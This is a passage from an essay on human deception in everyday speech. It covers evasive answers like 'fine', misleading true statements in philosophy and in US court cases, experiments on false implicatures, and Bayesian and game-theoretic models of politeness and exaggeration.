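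Someone who says "fine" to avoid questions, as in Sacks's account, is harder to classify. She would have less need to say it if the listener already knew how she was, so she is probably bluffing too, although most people would judge her much less harshly than the woman who wants money. Harm explains that difference better than intention does, because the lender may never get his money back, while the acquaintance has usually missed only a conversation.

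## True statements that mislead

A speaker can also deceive without saying anything false. When the acquaintance asks how she is, the woman who is about to lose her job might reply that work is keeping her busy. That would be true if she were spending her days handing over her projects, but he would probably think her job was safe. Some people would feel better about saying this than about saying "fine". Philosophers disagree about whether they should, and American courts have had to decide when the difference matters in law.

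### How a true answer deceives

Samuel Bronston, a film producer, gave an answer of this kind under oath in 1966. His company had run into financial trouble, and a creditor's lawyer was questioning him about its assets. The lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and Bronston said no. The lawyer then asked whether he ever had. Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

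His statement was true, but he falsely implicated that he had never had a Swiss account himself. He had kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years. The prosecutors who later charged him with perjury said he intended the lawyer to believe the false implicature.

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court described how the lawyer might have come to believe that Bronston had no account of his own. The lawyer had asked about Bronston's own accounts and heard about the company's. Competent witnesses don't usually answer with irrelevant facts, so he would look for a reason why Bronston had mentioned the company, and the obvious reason was that Bronston had no personal account to mention. Grice described this kind of reasoning, which depends on assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Bronston could have cancelled the implicature by adding "and so did I".

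By Bayes' rule, Bronston's reply could mislead only a lawyer who assumed he was being cooperative. Suppose the lawyer thinks it equally likely that Bronston did and didn't once have a personal account. Among cooperative witnesses, 40% of those who never had a personal account might mention the company's account instead, but only 2% of those who did have one. The answer should then lower the probability of a personal account from 50% to about 5%. But if a witness hiding a personal account would also mention the company's 40% of the time, the answer should leave the probability at 50%.

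### Does the listener share the blame?

In *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), the philosopher Jonathan Adler defended the common preference for misleading over lying. Part of his argument is that a misled listener draws the false conclusion himself from a true statement and, as a rational adult, is responsible for what he infers.

One difficulty is that believing a lie also requires an inference, since the listener has to assume that the speaker is being truthful. A listener misled by a true statement further assumes that the speaker is being relevant and forthcoming, so he contributes more to his own false belief, but the difference is one of degree. He hasn't been careless, since anyone who refused to draw such inferences couldn't hold a normal conversation.

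Jennifer Saul raises another objection in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012). A wrongdoer's act may be just as bad even if the victim is partly responsible for what happens to him. For example, a burglar is just as guilty if the owner forgot to lock the door.

Adler's argument works best when the listener has some reason to be suspicious and can easily ask again. The lawyer questioning Bronston was in that position, but the woman's acquaintance has no reason to doubt her and would seem rude if he asked whether "busy" meant she was fine.

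Saul concludes that misleading is not generally any better than lying, and supports this with pairs of cases that differ only in whether the speaker lies or misleads. In one, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him the day before, when he was well, but knows that he has since died in an accident. The doctor says, "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine." It is hard to see how this is morally better than saying "he's fine". In another, a cook who wants to kill a guest with a peanut allergy has used peanut oil in the meal. When she asks about the food, he truthfully says that he didn't put any peanuts in, and nobody would think even slightly better of him for avoiding a lie.

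These cases are persuasive, but they don't rule out a small moral difference between lying and misleading in ordinary cases. Attempted murder is so bad that a small difference in honesty would be impossible to notice, and kindness to a dying woman may excuse either. Saul allows exceptions for adversarial settings such as courtrooms. She also thinks we can learn something about the speaker from the choice between lying and misleading, even when it doesn't make the act better. Someone who avoids a falsehood because she thinks lying is wrong shows some concern for honesty, though another speaker may only want to be able to deny the deception later.

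### Which does more harm to trust?

Jonathan Webber and Clea Rees approach the question through trust but reach opposite conclusions. Webber argues in *Liar!* (2013) that lying does more damage than misleading, because once we catch someone in a lie, we can't rely on what she says or implies. If we catch her misleading us with a true statement, we have reason to distrust what she implies, but we can still rely on what she says outright. She therefore remains a useful source of information if we question her carefully.

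In *Better Lie!* (2014), Rees argues that lying is usually less wrong than misleading. A liar needs the listener to understand and accept what she says. A misleading speaker also needs the listener to work out what she must have meant, by assuming that she is trying to help. She therefore exploits more of the listener's trust, as well as his willingness to cooperate.

Webber and Rees could both be right about trust, because they are measuring different things. Webber considers how much credibility remains after the deception is discovered, while Rees considers how much trust the speaker abuses by deceiving. Similarly, a burglar who enters a friend's house with a spare key abuses more trust than a stranger who breaks a window, regardless of which one does more damage.

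Webber's argument also assumes that the listener can ask the speaker precise questions. A reader who discovers that a brochure is full of misleading truths can't question its writer, and gains little from knowing that each sentence is literally accurate. Even in conversation, people who have been misled may not make the distinction Webber describes, and may decide instead that the speaker is dishonest.

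In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Todd Rogers and colleagues studied negotiators who palter, meaning that they actively use true statements to create a false impression. In one of their examples, someone is selling a used car that sometimes fails to start. When a buyer asks about problems, the seller says that the car started without trouble on a very cold day last week.

Across two pilot studies and six experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that paltering, or misleading people with true statements, was common and that many negotiators preferred it to lying. Palterers tended to focus on the truth of their words, while the people they misled focused on the false impression they were given. Negotiators who paltered were likely to gain more from a deal than honest negotiators, but they risked deadlock and damage to their reputations.

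The harm to reputation shows that a true statement protects the speaker less than she might expect. This evidence doesn't settle whether Webber or Rees is right, because both compare misleading with lying rather than with honesty. A better test would have some people discover a lie and others a misleading truth, then measure how much each group believed the speaker's next plain statement.

Targets also judged a misleading truth more harshly when it answered a direct question than when the speaker volunteered it. This fits poorly with Adler's argument if we take that argument as a guide to ordinary moral judgement. A buyer who asks directly has done more to protect himself and seems to feel entitled to a straight answer.

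### What the speaker is committed to

Other philosophers explain the difference between lying and misleading by what a speaker can later deny. Andreas Stokke uses the example of Dennis, who is looking forward to Paul's party but doesn't want his annoying friend Rebecca to come. When she asks whether he is going, he would be lying if he said "No, I'm not going", but only misleading her if he said "I have to work", which is true during the day. Stokke argues that after the second answer, Dennis can still point out that he never claimed he wasn't going.

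Stokke also thinks that what a speaker says depends on the question she is answering. Suppose a job applicant tells an interviewer "I've just finished my book", when she has just finished reading one. She has lied if he asked what she has written, because "my book" could then only mean a book she wrote. If he asked about her weekend, the same words might only mislead him.

Emanuel Viebahn's *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (2021) defines a lie as a communication that commits the speaker to something she believes false. She commits herself to a claim by taking on the responsibility to defend it as something she knows if challenged. Implicatures usually don't commit her in this way, but she can commit herself without asserting anything, as when an estate agent who has had no offers asks, "Did you know that we've had three offers today?" Stokke holds that a question can mislead but can't be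 a lie. *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, by Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, found that ordinary speakers do count a question as a lie when it takes for granted something the speaker believes false and wants to convey.

Dennis may not be able to fall back on the literal meaning of his words as easily as Stokke supposes. *Lying, Deceptive Implicatures, and Commitment* (Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer, 2022) points out that "I have to work" answers Rebecca's question only if it means that he isn't going. If he then turns up at the party, insisting that he only claimed to have work is unlikely to calm her down. The doctor's reply to the dying woman is different, because a doctor who knew nothing of the accident could sensibly have given the same answer. The paper concludes that commitment comes in degrees, and that some implicatures carry enough of it to count as lies.

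The woman's "work is keeping me busy" is closer to the doctor's reply. It makes sense as small talk even if the acquaintance infers nothing about her job, so on this account she is only weakly committed to the claim that her job is safe. Her remark is therefore more plausibly a case of merely misleading than Dennis's answer is, although it may leave the listener just as mistaken.

### Do people call it lying?

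Experiments on whether ordinary speakers count false implicatures as lies have given conflicting results. In *Are false implicatures lies?*, Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) analysed answers from 60 Americans who had each read 15 short dialogues. Each dialogue had three versions, in which the final line was honest, plainly false, or true but with a false implicature. Twenty people read each version and rated it from 1 ("definitely not a lie") to 7 ("definitely a lie").

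Lie ratings averaged 1.41 for the honest versions, 3.01 for the false implicatures and 6.18 for the plain lies, excluding a dialogue that relied on irony. Participants clearly rated only two of the 15 false implicatures as lies and 11 as not lies. In one dialogue, a man says "I won the lottery and bought a house" although he bought the house first. His statement averaged 1.9, even though everyone in an earlier test thought it suggested that he won the lottery first.

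The statement rated most strongly as a lie, at 6.5, was "I ate three", said by a woman who had eaten all six of her roommate's cupcakes. Weissman and Terkourafi think people judge lies by what a speaker says rather than what she implicates. They suggest this apparent exception arises because "three" may mean "exactly three", in which case her statement is false and there is no implicature.

Wiegmann and colleagues found that people were much more willing to call deceptive implicatures lies. Of the 371 people in their analysis, 185 judged 14 stories with deceptive implicatures, while the rest judged honest or plainly false versions. Participants rated their agreement that the speaker had lied on a seven-point scale. Ten of the 14 deceptive implicatures scored significantly above the midpoint, and only one scored significantly below it, a story in which the speaker says she believes something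 that she in fact knows. Every deceptive implicature still scored lower than the corresponding plain lie.

In one of the stories, Robert wants to make trouble for Ben, the mayor of his town. He tells friends, "In the hotel bar I saw Ben kissing a woman!" He leaves out that the woman was Ben's wife. People who were first asked whether Robert had lied gave that claim an average rating of 5.3. A separate group gave an average of only 2.1 to the claim that his statement was factually false. Evidently, many people are willing to call someone a liar while accepting that what he said was true.

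Wiegmann and colleagues then tested what best predicted these ratings. They asked one group whether the speaker had lied and another whether he had "committed himself" to the false claim. Across the 14 stories, average ratings of lying correlated at 0.87 with average ratings of commitment, compared with 0.68 for how likely listeners were to believe the claim and 0.46 for whether the statement was false. This gives some support to the accounts based on commitment, but there were only 14 stories, and saying "he committed himself to the claim that she wasn't his wife" is close to saying that he lied about it.

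Earlier findings are also mixed. In *How the truth can make a great lie*, Wiegmann and Willemsen tested eight cases with about 100 participants per case. In each case, most participants agreed that the speaker had lied. In two smaller studies by other researchers, participants leaned towards calling the statements lies, but less firmly than they did for outright falsehoods.

The choice of stories probably explains much of the conflict. We know why Robert would want to mislead his friends. The lottery winner has no obvious reason to care which event his listener thinks came first, so people may treat his sentence as merely imprecise. Weissman and Terkourafi tried to rule out this kind of explanation by asking 40 other people how likely each character was to lie in that situation. The answers did not correlate significantly with the lie ratings. However, these people never saw what the character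 went on to say, so the test doesn't show whether readers of the full dialogue thought he was trying to deceive anyone.

Neither main experiment supports a general rule that false implicatures are lies, or a general rule that they aren't. Individuals were not consistent either. In Wiegmann and colleagues' study, 42% of those who judged the implicatures strongly agreed that one speaker had lied and strongly disagreed that another had.

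### Where American courts draw the line

A court has to decide whether a misleading answer is perjury, and can't just rate it 5.3 out of 7. The judge at Bronston's trial told the jury that an answer could be perjury if it was literally true but false in context, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the federal perjury law applies to witnesses who state something they don't believe, and Bronston believed what he had stated.

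The justices accepted that someone in casual conversation might reasonably take his answer as a denial, but they thought the lawyer should have noticed the evasion and asked again. They also worried about honest witnesses, who often miss the point of a question under pressure and might be afraid to testify if juries could guess at their intentions. They noted that fraud law more readily punishes misleading selections of true statements because a fraudster chooses and arranges the facts himself, whereas lawyers largely control what a witness is asked to disclose. Their reasoning is close to Adler's view that the listener shares responsibility, but here the listener is a professional who can keep asking.

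The Supreme Court treated irrelevance in almost the opposite way from Wiegmann and colleagues. They argue that Dennis's failure to address the question ties him more firmly to the implicature, since nothing else would make sense of his answer. The Court thought the lawyer should have been on guard because Bronston hadn't answered the question. Both positions are reasonable in their settings, because friends are entitled to assume cooperation and lawyers questioning a reluctant witness are not.

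A direct answer gives a witness less protection. The trial judge had imagined someone who entered a shop 50 times in a day and, when asked how often, answered "five times". He thought this might be perjury even though it was technically true. The justices doubted that it was even technically true, since an answer's truth depends on the question. Stokke similarly argues that what a speaker says depends on the question. Oddly, then, a witness with something to hide may be safer giving a true answer to a different question than understating the answer to the one he was asked.

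The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. United States* (2025) dealt with a statement made outside a courtroom. Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans, the first for $110,000. After the bank failed, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, became responsible for collecting the debt. Thompson received a bill for about $269,000, including interest. He phoned to dispute it and said he thought he had borrowed $110,000.

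A jury convicted him under a law against knowingly making "any false statement" to influence the FDIC. An appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that his words were at least misleading. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this was not enough, because a misleading statement can be true. A surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" may be telling the truth even if 99 of the patients died. Congress had also written "false or misleading" into many other laws but left "misleading" out of this one.

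This protects misleading truths less than it seems to, because the justices agreed that context helps determine whether a statement is false. Thompson himself conceded that his words would have been false in reply to "did you borrow $269,000?". Justice Samuel Alito gave the example of a girl who has eaten all 12 cookies on a plate. When her mother asks whether she ate them all, she says "I ate three". Alito considered this false in context and saw no clear line between such statements and merely misleading ones. The participants who rated the cupcake dialogue would presumably also consider the girl's answer false.

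The court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether a reasonable jury could find Thompson's statements false. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought there was little left to decide, because the trial judge had told the jury to convict only if the statements were false.

Rules for companies that sell shares are stricter. Rule 10b-5(b) of the US Securities and Exchange Commission forbids false statements about important facts, and also forbids leaving out facts when this makes a company's other statements misleading. A true but misleading statement can therefore break the rule. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not.

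Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. An international regulation was about to restrict the use of this oil in shipping, but Macquarie didn't discuss this in its public offering documents. When it later announced that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued, arguing among other things that a separate regulation had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

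The justices held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", so an investor has to identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. In a pure omission, someone says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. A child who has eaten a whole cake tells a half-truth if he tells his parents that he had dessert, and makes a pure omission if he doesn't mention it at all.

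Moab had argued that investors know companies must report such threats, and so have reason to take silence to mean there are none. This is the same kind of inference as the one from "some" to "not all". The justices rejected the argument because the rule refers to "statements made", and because accepting it would turn every failure to disclose a required fact into a half-truth. A company's silence can still deceive investors who trust it to follow the disclosure rules, but they can't sue under this rule over silence alone.

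## What "fine" signals when there is pressure to say it

Misleading someone with true statements takes some ingenuity, and most people who don't want to discuss their troubles just say "fine". When the woman who is about to lose her job says it, how much her acquaintance should believe her depends mainly on how often people say "fine" when they aren't.

Suppose that 70% of his acquaintances are well at any given time, and that people who are well always say "fine". If the others say it with probability f, he should put the probability that someone who says "fine" is well at

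0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × f)

| Chance of a false "fine" (f) | Probability that the speaker is well |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 90% | 72% |
| 100% | 70% |

If half of the people in trouble admit it, "fine" is still fairly reassuring, but if only one in ten does, the answer raises the listener's confidence that the speaker is fine by just two percentage points.

The same speaker can have a different f for each listener. Sacks observed that people have rules about who should hear which troubles. If the woman hides bad news from her sister 20% of the time and from a colleague 90% of the time, then after hearing "fine" her sister can be 92% confident that she is fine, but the colleague should be only 72% confident. A listener who is unsure of f can use its average. If he thinks 50% and 100% are equally likely, he should use 75%, which makes him 76% confident.

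Pressure makes the answer "not great" rarer but no less informative. In this simple model, people who are well never say it, so it proves that the speaker isn't well, however strong the pressure. But when f is 90%, only 3% of his acquaintances will give that answer.

### Ruling out the worst

Some troubles are also worse than others. Suppose 70% of people are well and always say "fine", 25% are doing poorly and say it 90% of the time, and 5% are in dire trouble and say it 30% of the time. Overall, people say "fine" 94% of the time.

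| How the speaker is | Before any answer | After "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Well | 70% | 74.5% |
| Poor | 25% | 23.9% |
| Dire | 5% | 1.6% |

Hearing "fine" barely changes the probability that the speaker is doing poorly, but it cuts the probability of dire trouble by two thirds. This is what gjm meant by conceding that "fine" may still suggest that things are not at their worst. The answer is therefore some evidence about whether a friend needs an ambulance, but almost none about whether the friend is happy at work.

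However, this assumes that people in dire trouble hide it less than people with ordinary problems do. That seems right for a broken leg or a house fire. It is much less obvious for debt, addiction or despair, which people may hide because the problem is serious. If people in dire trouble said "fine" 95% of the time, the answer would lower the probability of dire trouble only from 5% to 4.9%.

### How complaints come to sound worse

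Pressure to say "fine" also changes what listeners should infer from other answers, such as the mild complaint "could be better". Using the same three groups, the table compares a place where people answer freely with one where they feel this pressure.

| How the speaker is | Says it when free to | Says it under pressure | Listener's belief if people answer freely | Listener's belief under pressure |
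|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 10% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Poor | 80% | 10% | 73% | 45% |
| Dire | 10% | 60% | 2% | 55% |

When people answer freely, "could be better" has roughly its literal meaning. Under pressure to say "fine", most people with ordinary problems do so, and many in dire trouble say "could be better" instead of "awful". A listener who hears "could be better" under that pressure should think dire trouble more likely than not.

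This is unfortunate for a woman who has an ordinary problem and wants to be honest. She chooses the words that describe her situation best, and her acquaintance reasons correctly, but he still concludes that she is probably worse off than she is. She can correct him by explaining, but that starts the conversation that "fine" would have avoided.

The effect can also reinforce itself. When people with ordinary problems notice that a mild complaint alarms their friends, they have another reason to say "fine". If only 3% of them still said "could be better", the probability that someone who says it is in dire trouble would rise from 55% to 80%.

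### Guarded answers

People can also hint at trouble in their answers without complaining. Gail Jefferson (1980) examined such answers in *On "trouble-premonitory" response to inquiry*, where "trouble-premonitory" means giving advance warning of a problem. *Phone opening gendered talk*, which draws on her work, treats "Fine. How are you" as an entirely routine reply. But "pretty good I guess" may suggest that something is wrong, as may a pause before the answer or a failure to return the question.

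A guarded answer lets the listener ask what has happened or treat the reply as ordinary and move on, without either person having to acknowledge that the speaker hinted at anything. *Reflections on research on telephone conversation* includes a call in which this seems to happen. Ava asks Bee how she has been, and Bee says she guesses she is surviving. Ava replies "That's good" and asks about someone else. We can't tell from the words alone whether Bee was hinting at anything or, if she was, whether Ava missed the hint or decided not to ask.

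The same phrase can be a warning from one person and a habit for another. Michigan Public's *Going through the conversational motions* (2019) gives "pretty good" as an example of a perfectly routine reply. What matters is how often people say it when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 25% of people in some kind of trouble say "pretty good", compared with 5% of people who are well. If 30% of people are in trouble, the phrase raises the probability of trouble to

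(0.30 × 0.25) / (0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 68%

If people who are well also say it 25% of the time, the probability stays at 30%. A friend who knows the speaker's habits can therefore notice a hint that a stranger would miss, or avoid seeing one that isn't there.

"Pretty good" also shows how lying and deceiving can differ. When the woman is about to lose her job, it is literally just as false as "fine", and arguably more so. But if her friend knows that she normally says "fine", "pretty good" leaves him closer to the truth than "fine" would.

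### Exaggeration that listeners expect

Answers to "How are you?" form a rough scale from "awful" to "great", and people can exaggerate by moving up it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) analyses what happens when exaggerating has a downside for the speaker, such as a penalty, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. Kartik's scale has a top, which makes it more like the answers to a greeting than the scale in Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, which has none.

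Let t be how well the speaker really is, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. She claims to be at x, and the listener forms an estimate, a. He wants his estimate to be accurate, while she wants it to be higher than the truth by an amount b. In Kartik's main example, her payoff is

−(a − t − b)² − k(x − t)²

The first term is her loss when his estimate differs from the one she wants. The second is her loss from lying, weighted by k.

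If he took every claim literally, a small exaggeration would cost her almost nothing and would bring his estimate closer to the one she wants. Everyone would therefore exaggerate a little. He would come to expect this and subtract it, so she would then have to exaggerate just to get credit for being as well as she is. Kartik finds an equilibrium in which almost everyone overstates how well they are. For claims below the top of the scale, the listener works back to the truth with the formula

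t = x − (b/k)(1 − e^(−kx/b))

The table shows the results when b is 0.25 and k is 1.

| How well she is | What she claims | What he would believe if she told the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

A woman at 0.50 claims 0.74, and the listener correctly concludes that she is at 0.50. She gains nothing by exaggerating, but she can't safely stop, because he would take an honest 0.50 to mean 0.28. Under the payoff formula, exaggerating lowers her payoff by 0.12, and honesty would lower it by 0.22. If she could be honest and trusted, it would fall by only 0.06.

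Near the top of the scale, people run out of room to exaggerate. Everyone above about 0.66 claims 1, so a listener who hears "Great!" can conclude only that the speaker is somewhere between about 0.66 and 1, which is less precise than what the listener can conclude from a middling answer.

People exaggerate less when the penalty for lying, k, is larger. If k is 4 instead of 1, the woman at 0.50 claims only 0.56, and the listener would take an honest 0.50 to mean 0.44. But if the penalty is small and people badly want to seem well, for instance when k is 0.2 and b is 0.5, everyone claims 1 and the listener learns nothing, just as when everyone says "fine".

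Kartik also considers a speaker who is free to decline to answer. If she always wants to seem as well as possible, there is an equilibrium in which the listener assumes the worst about anyone who declines. The listener also assumes the worst that a vague answer allows, so he takes "somewhere between all right and great" to mean "all right". He would assume the worst even about a woman who says "I'd rather not say" on principle.

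Kartik illustrates his model with stock analysts, who tend to give inflated recommendations when their firm has helped the company sell its shares, although they also gain from a reputation for accuracy. The model fits analysts better than it fits greetings, because an investor can roughly estimate what an analyst stands to gain. The listener in the model knows both b and k, whereas the woman's acquaintance has to guess how much she wants to seem well and how much she minds lying. If he knows that she is unusually reluctant to lie, he can take her answer almost at face value.

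### Softening bad news about the listener

So far the speaker has been protecting herself. People also shade the truth to spare the listener's feelings, which creates pressure of another kind. Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, tested whether listeners allow for it. They asked 53 students in Toulouse to imagine writing a poem for a club, whose five other members discuss it in private. One member then reports either "Some people loved your poem" or "Some people hated your poem". The students said whether it was possible that everyone had loved or hated it. (Each student also read a similar story about a recipe.)

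When the report was "loved", 83% of the students took "some" to mean "not all", as people usually do. When it was "hated", only 58% did. Fourteen students made this inference for "loved" but not for "hated", and only one did the reverse.

Bayes' rule explains why kindness would have this effect. In the apple example, hearing "some" lowered the probability of "all" from 50% to 25%. If a kind speaker who knows that everyone hated the poem says "some" 90% of the time, rather than a third, the probability that everyone hated it falls only from 50% to 47%.

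Another possible explanation was that it hardly matters whether everyone hated the poem, because a poet who hears that some people did may decide never to read it again. To test this, Bonnefon and colleagues gave stories to 120 students in Durham. The criticism in each story concerned either the listener's own work or a stranger's. In one, "some people" had hated either a chilli the listener had cooked or one from a restaurant. The students rated from 1 to 10 how likely the speaker would be to say "some" if she knew that all six people had felt that way.

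| Whose work | "Some people loved" | "Some people hated" |
|---|---|---|
| The listener's | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Someone else's | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, which suggests that the students were taking kindness into account. The evidence that the two rows differ is weaker (p = 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance).

In a third experiment, 50 students judged speakers who said "some" although they knew that all six people shared the same opinion of the listener's work. The students gave this an average of 3.0 out of 10 for accuracy and honesty, whether the opinion was good or bad, compared with 7.1 when only three of the six agreed. But they rated it 7.3 for kindness when everyone had hated the work and 3.7 when everyone had loved it. They evidently saw that a speaker can be less informative in order to be kind.

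### Understanding a remark and believing it

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to infer "not all" from "some" when the news is bad for them. Mazzarella (2015), in *Politeness, Relevance and Scalar Inferences*, objected that the study's question measured what listeners believed about the world, which may differ from what they thought the speaker meant.

In one of Mazzarella's examples, Jane and Henry have quarrelled before a dinner party. Every guest has arrived, but Jane calls to Henry in the kitchen that "some of the guests have arrived". She wants him to think that others are still coming, so that he will be flustered when he finds everyone waiting for the food. Henry understands that she means "not all", but he suspects a trick and concludes that all the guests are there. Similarly, a listener might understand that a speaker means "not everyone hated your poem"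 and still not believe it.

*Believing What You're Told* (Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues, 2018) looked for evidence of this in response times. An earlier experiment by Bonnefon and others had found that people were slower to accept that "everybody" might have hated something, but it measured the time they spent on the remark and the question together. The 2018 study showed the two on separate screens. Participants imagined giving a speech to a small meeting and hearing from Denise that some people had loved or hated it. They then said whether it was possible that everybody had.

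In the first study, with 292 people in the analysis, 45% said yes for "hated" and 32% for "loved". In the second, with 294 others, the story made clear that Denise had spoken to everyone in the audience. Again 45% said yes for "hated", but only 12.5% did for "loved". This fits Mill's condition. If Denise might not know everyone's opinion, she has an innocent reason to say "some". Once she does know, kindness is the most obvious reason left to say "some" when "all" is true, and it applies only to bad news.

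These studies clearly confirm that people are less willing to rule out "all" when the news is bad, but the evidence for why is weaker. People who thought everybody might have hated the speech did not take noticeably longer to read Denise's remark, but they took longer to answer the question. In the second study, they averaged 5.6 seconds, compared with 4.6 for those who said no. When the news was good, the two groups took about the same time.

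This is what we would expect if people first understand "not all" and then doubt it. However, the key statistical tests fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in both studies (p = 0.06 and 0.08), and only one further analysis, in the second study, reached it (p = 0.03). The method also relies on people having finished interpreting the remark when they click to the next screen, but some might still be thinking about what Denise meant while they read the question.

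Which account is right makes little difference to what the listener ends up believing, but it matters more for judging Denise. If listeners take her "some" to leave "all" open, she has been tactful but not misleading. If they take her to mean "not all", she has implied something false, and they have avoided being misled only because they were vigilant. The woman's acquaintance may be vigilant in the same way, taking "fine" to mean that she is well without quite believing it.

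Softening the news may do the listener little practical harm. In the first study, participants had told Denise that they were thinking of giving the speech again. When she answered that some people hated it, only 7% thought she meant that they should give it again.

### Wanting to seem both kind and honest

Modellers can build kindness into the Rational Speech Act model, whose basic speaker wants only to inform. Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, give the speaker three goals. Ann has heard Bob recite a poem, and Bob asks how it was. The value to Ann of a sentence u, when the poem's true quality is s, is

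w1 × ln L1(s | u) + w2 × V(u) + w3 × ln L1(φ | u) − C(u)

The first term rewards Ann for giving Bob an accurate idea of the poem's quality. V(u) is how good he will think his poem was, and so how pleased he will be. The third term is about how Ann looks to Bob, who will wonder whether she is being honest or just nice, and φ is the mixture of the two that she wants him to see. The weights w1, w2 and w3 are how much she cares about each goal, and C(u) is again the effort of saying the sentence.

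The basic model rules out false sentences as long as the speaker gives any weight to informing, so a reward for kindness alone would not make her say anything false. Yoon and colleagues instead use graded meanings, based partly on the judgements of 51 people, so a word can fit a situation slightly. If "fine" fits even slightly when someone isn't well, a speaker who cares enough about pleasing the listener will sometimes say it.

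A simpler version with only the first two goals shows how this could produce a false "fine". Suppose "fine" fits someone who isn't well to a degree of 0.2, and "not great" fits only people who aren't well. Suppose also that the acquaintance's pleasure is 1 if he thinks the speaker is well and 0 if he thinks she isn't. Let 70% of people be well, as before, and set the speaker's rationality, α, to 1. A woman who isn't well then says "fine" 7% of the time if she cares only about informing him, 31% if she cares equally about informing and pleasing him, and 64% if she gives informing a tenth of the weight and pleasing the rest. These rates replace f. A listener who knew her priorities and heard "fine" would be 97%, 88% or 78% confident, respectively, that she was well. The exact figures depend on arbitrary choices, but they show how f can follow from what a speaker wants.

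Yoon and colleagues tested the full model on 202 people in the United States. Each person read 12 short scenarios. In each scenario, Ann thought a performance deserved between zero and three hearts, and she wanted to be informative, kind or both. Participants chose what she would say by combining "It was" or "It wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing".

When Ann wanted to be both kind and informative about a bad performance, participants often had her say something like "It wasn't terrible". In the model, she chooses such phrases because she cares about her image. She would seem unkind if she said "It was terrible" and dishonest if she said "It was amazing". "It wasn't terrible" is not very accurate or flattering, but it suggests that she cares about being both informative and kind.

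The full model accounted for 97% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 92% for a version without the concern for image and 83% for one with only the goal of informing. A version without kindness accounted for 96%, so these percentages alone are weak evidence for the full model. But a comparison that penalizes flexible models favoured the full model by at least 50,000 to 1, and only the full model reproduced the strong preference for phrases like "not terrible" about the worst performances. Yoon and colleagues had registered their analysis in advance.

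The concern for image had the largest weight in all three conditions, even when participants were told only to be informative. These weights don't directly measure people's motives, since Yoon and colleagues chose them to fit the answers. The participants were also picking from eight phrases for an imaginary speaker, with no friendship at risk.

The model also predicts how Bob should interpret what he hears, although this experiment tested only speakers. If Ann says "amazing", she may have loved the poem or may just be kind. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because kindness would never lead her to say it. For the same reason, the shop assistant's criticism was more informative than her praise.

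A speaker's concern for her image can also make her more negative. In the model, someone who wants to seem informative should be more negative than someone who is informative, because listeners can't attribute harsh remarks to kindness. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a whole group could become overly critical in this way. Answers to "How are you?" could change similarly among people who admire frankness. If members gained respect for admitting to problems, some would exaggerate them, and "not great" would become weaker evidence of trouble.

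### How often people say "fine" and mean it

None of these models gives the rate of false "fines", but mental health charities have commissioned surveys that seem to measure it. The best known is probably OnePoll's *Mental Health Foundation I'm Fine survey* of 2,000 adults in the United Kingdom. It reports that the average adult says "I'm fine" 14 times a week, but that only 19% really mean it. When asked why, 34% of those who say it chose convenience and 23% thought the person asking wasn't really interested.

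The 19% probably understates how often people who say "fine" are well. Many respondents who didn't "really mean it" were likely answering out of habit, without considering how they felt, and some of them were presumably fine. If people who are well say "fine" at least as often as everyone else, hearing it can't make a listener less confident that the speaker is well. So if only 19% of people who say "fine" were well, at most 19% of all people would be well, which seems unlikely.

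The published figures are also hard to reconcile. OnePoll says that 22% of men and 10% of women always lie about how they feel. NCPS's *I'm Fine campaign*, which describes the same survey, gives the overall figure as one in ten, which would require nearly everyone surveyed to be a woman. The campaign also reports that 59% of people expect a lie when they ask others how they are feeling. This measures what listeners expect rather than what speakers do, and "How are you feeling?" is a more searching question than "How are you?". The Foundation's chief executive, Jenny Edwards, said that many people are "just sticking to a script". gjm sees the custom the same way, but Edwards thought it created an illusion of support.

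A survey for the campaign Time to Change came closer to measuring f. Mental Health Today's *Ask twice people urged as new research shows three quarters of Brits* reports that about three quarters of people would say they were fine even if they were struggling with a mental health problem. If f were 75% for every kind of trouble, "fine" would raise the probability that the speaker is well from 70% to 76%.

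The result also matters for gjm's point that "fine" rules out the worst. In the calculation with three groups, people in dire trouble said "fine" only 30% of the time. If they said it 75% of the time, the answer would lower the probability of dire trouble from 5% to 3.9%, rather than to 1.6%. So "fine" may be much better evidence against a burst pipe than against depression.

The reasons people gave Time to Change suggest that they say "fine" both to protect themselves and out of consideration for others. In the survey of over 2,000 people, 54% said that someone who asks how they are doesn't necessarily want an honest answer, and 52% didn't want to burden others. The campaign advised asking twice. In the model, this helps only if f is lower for the second question, which is plausible because asking again shows that the listener wants to know. In the same survey, 39% said they would be honest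 only if they were confident that a friend or relative really wanted to listen.

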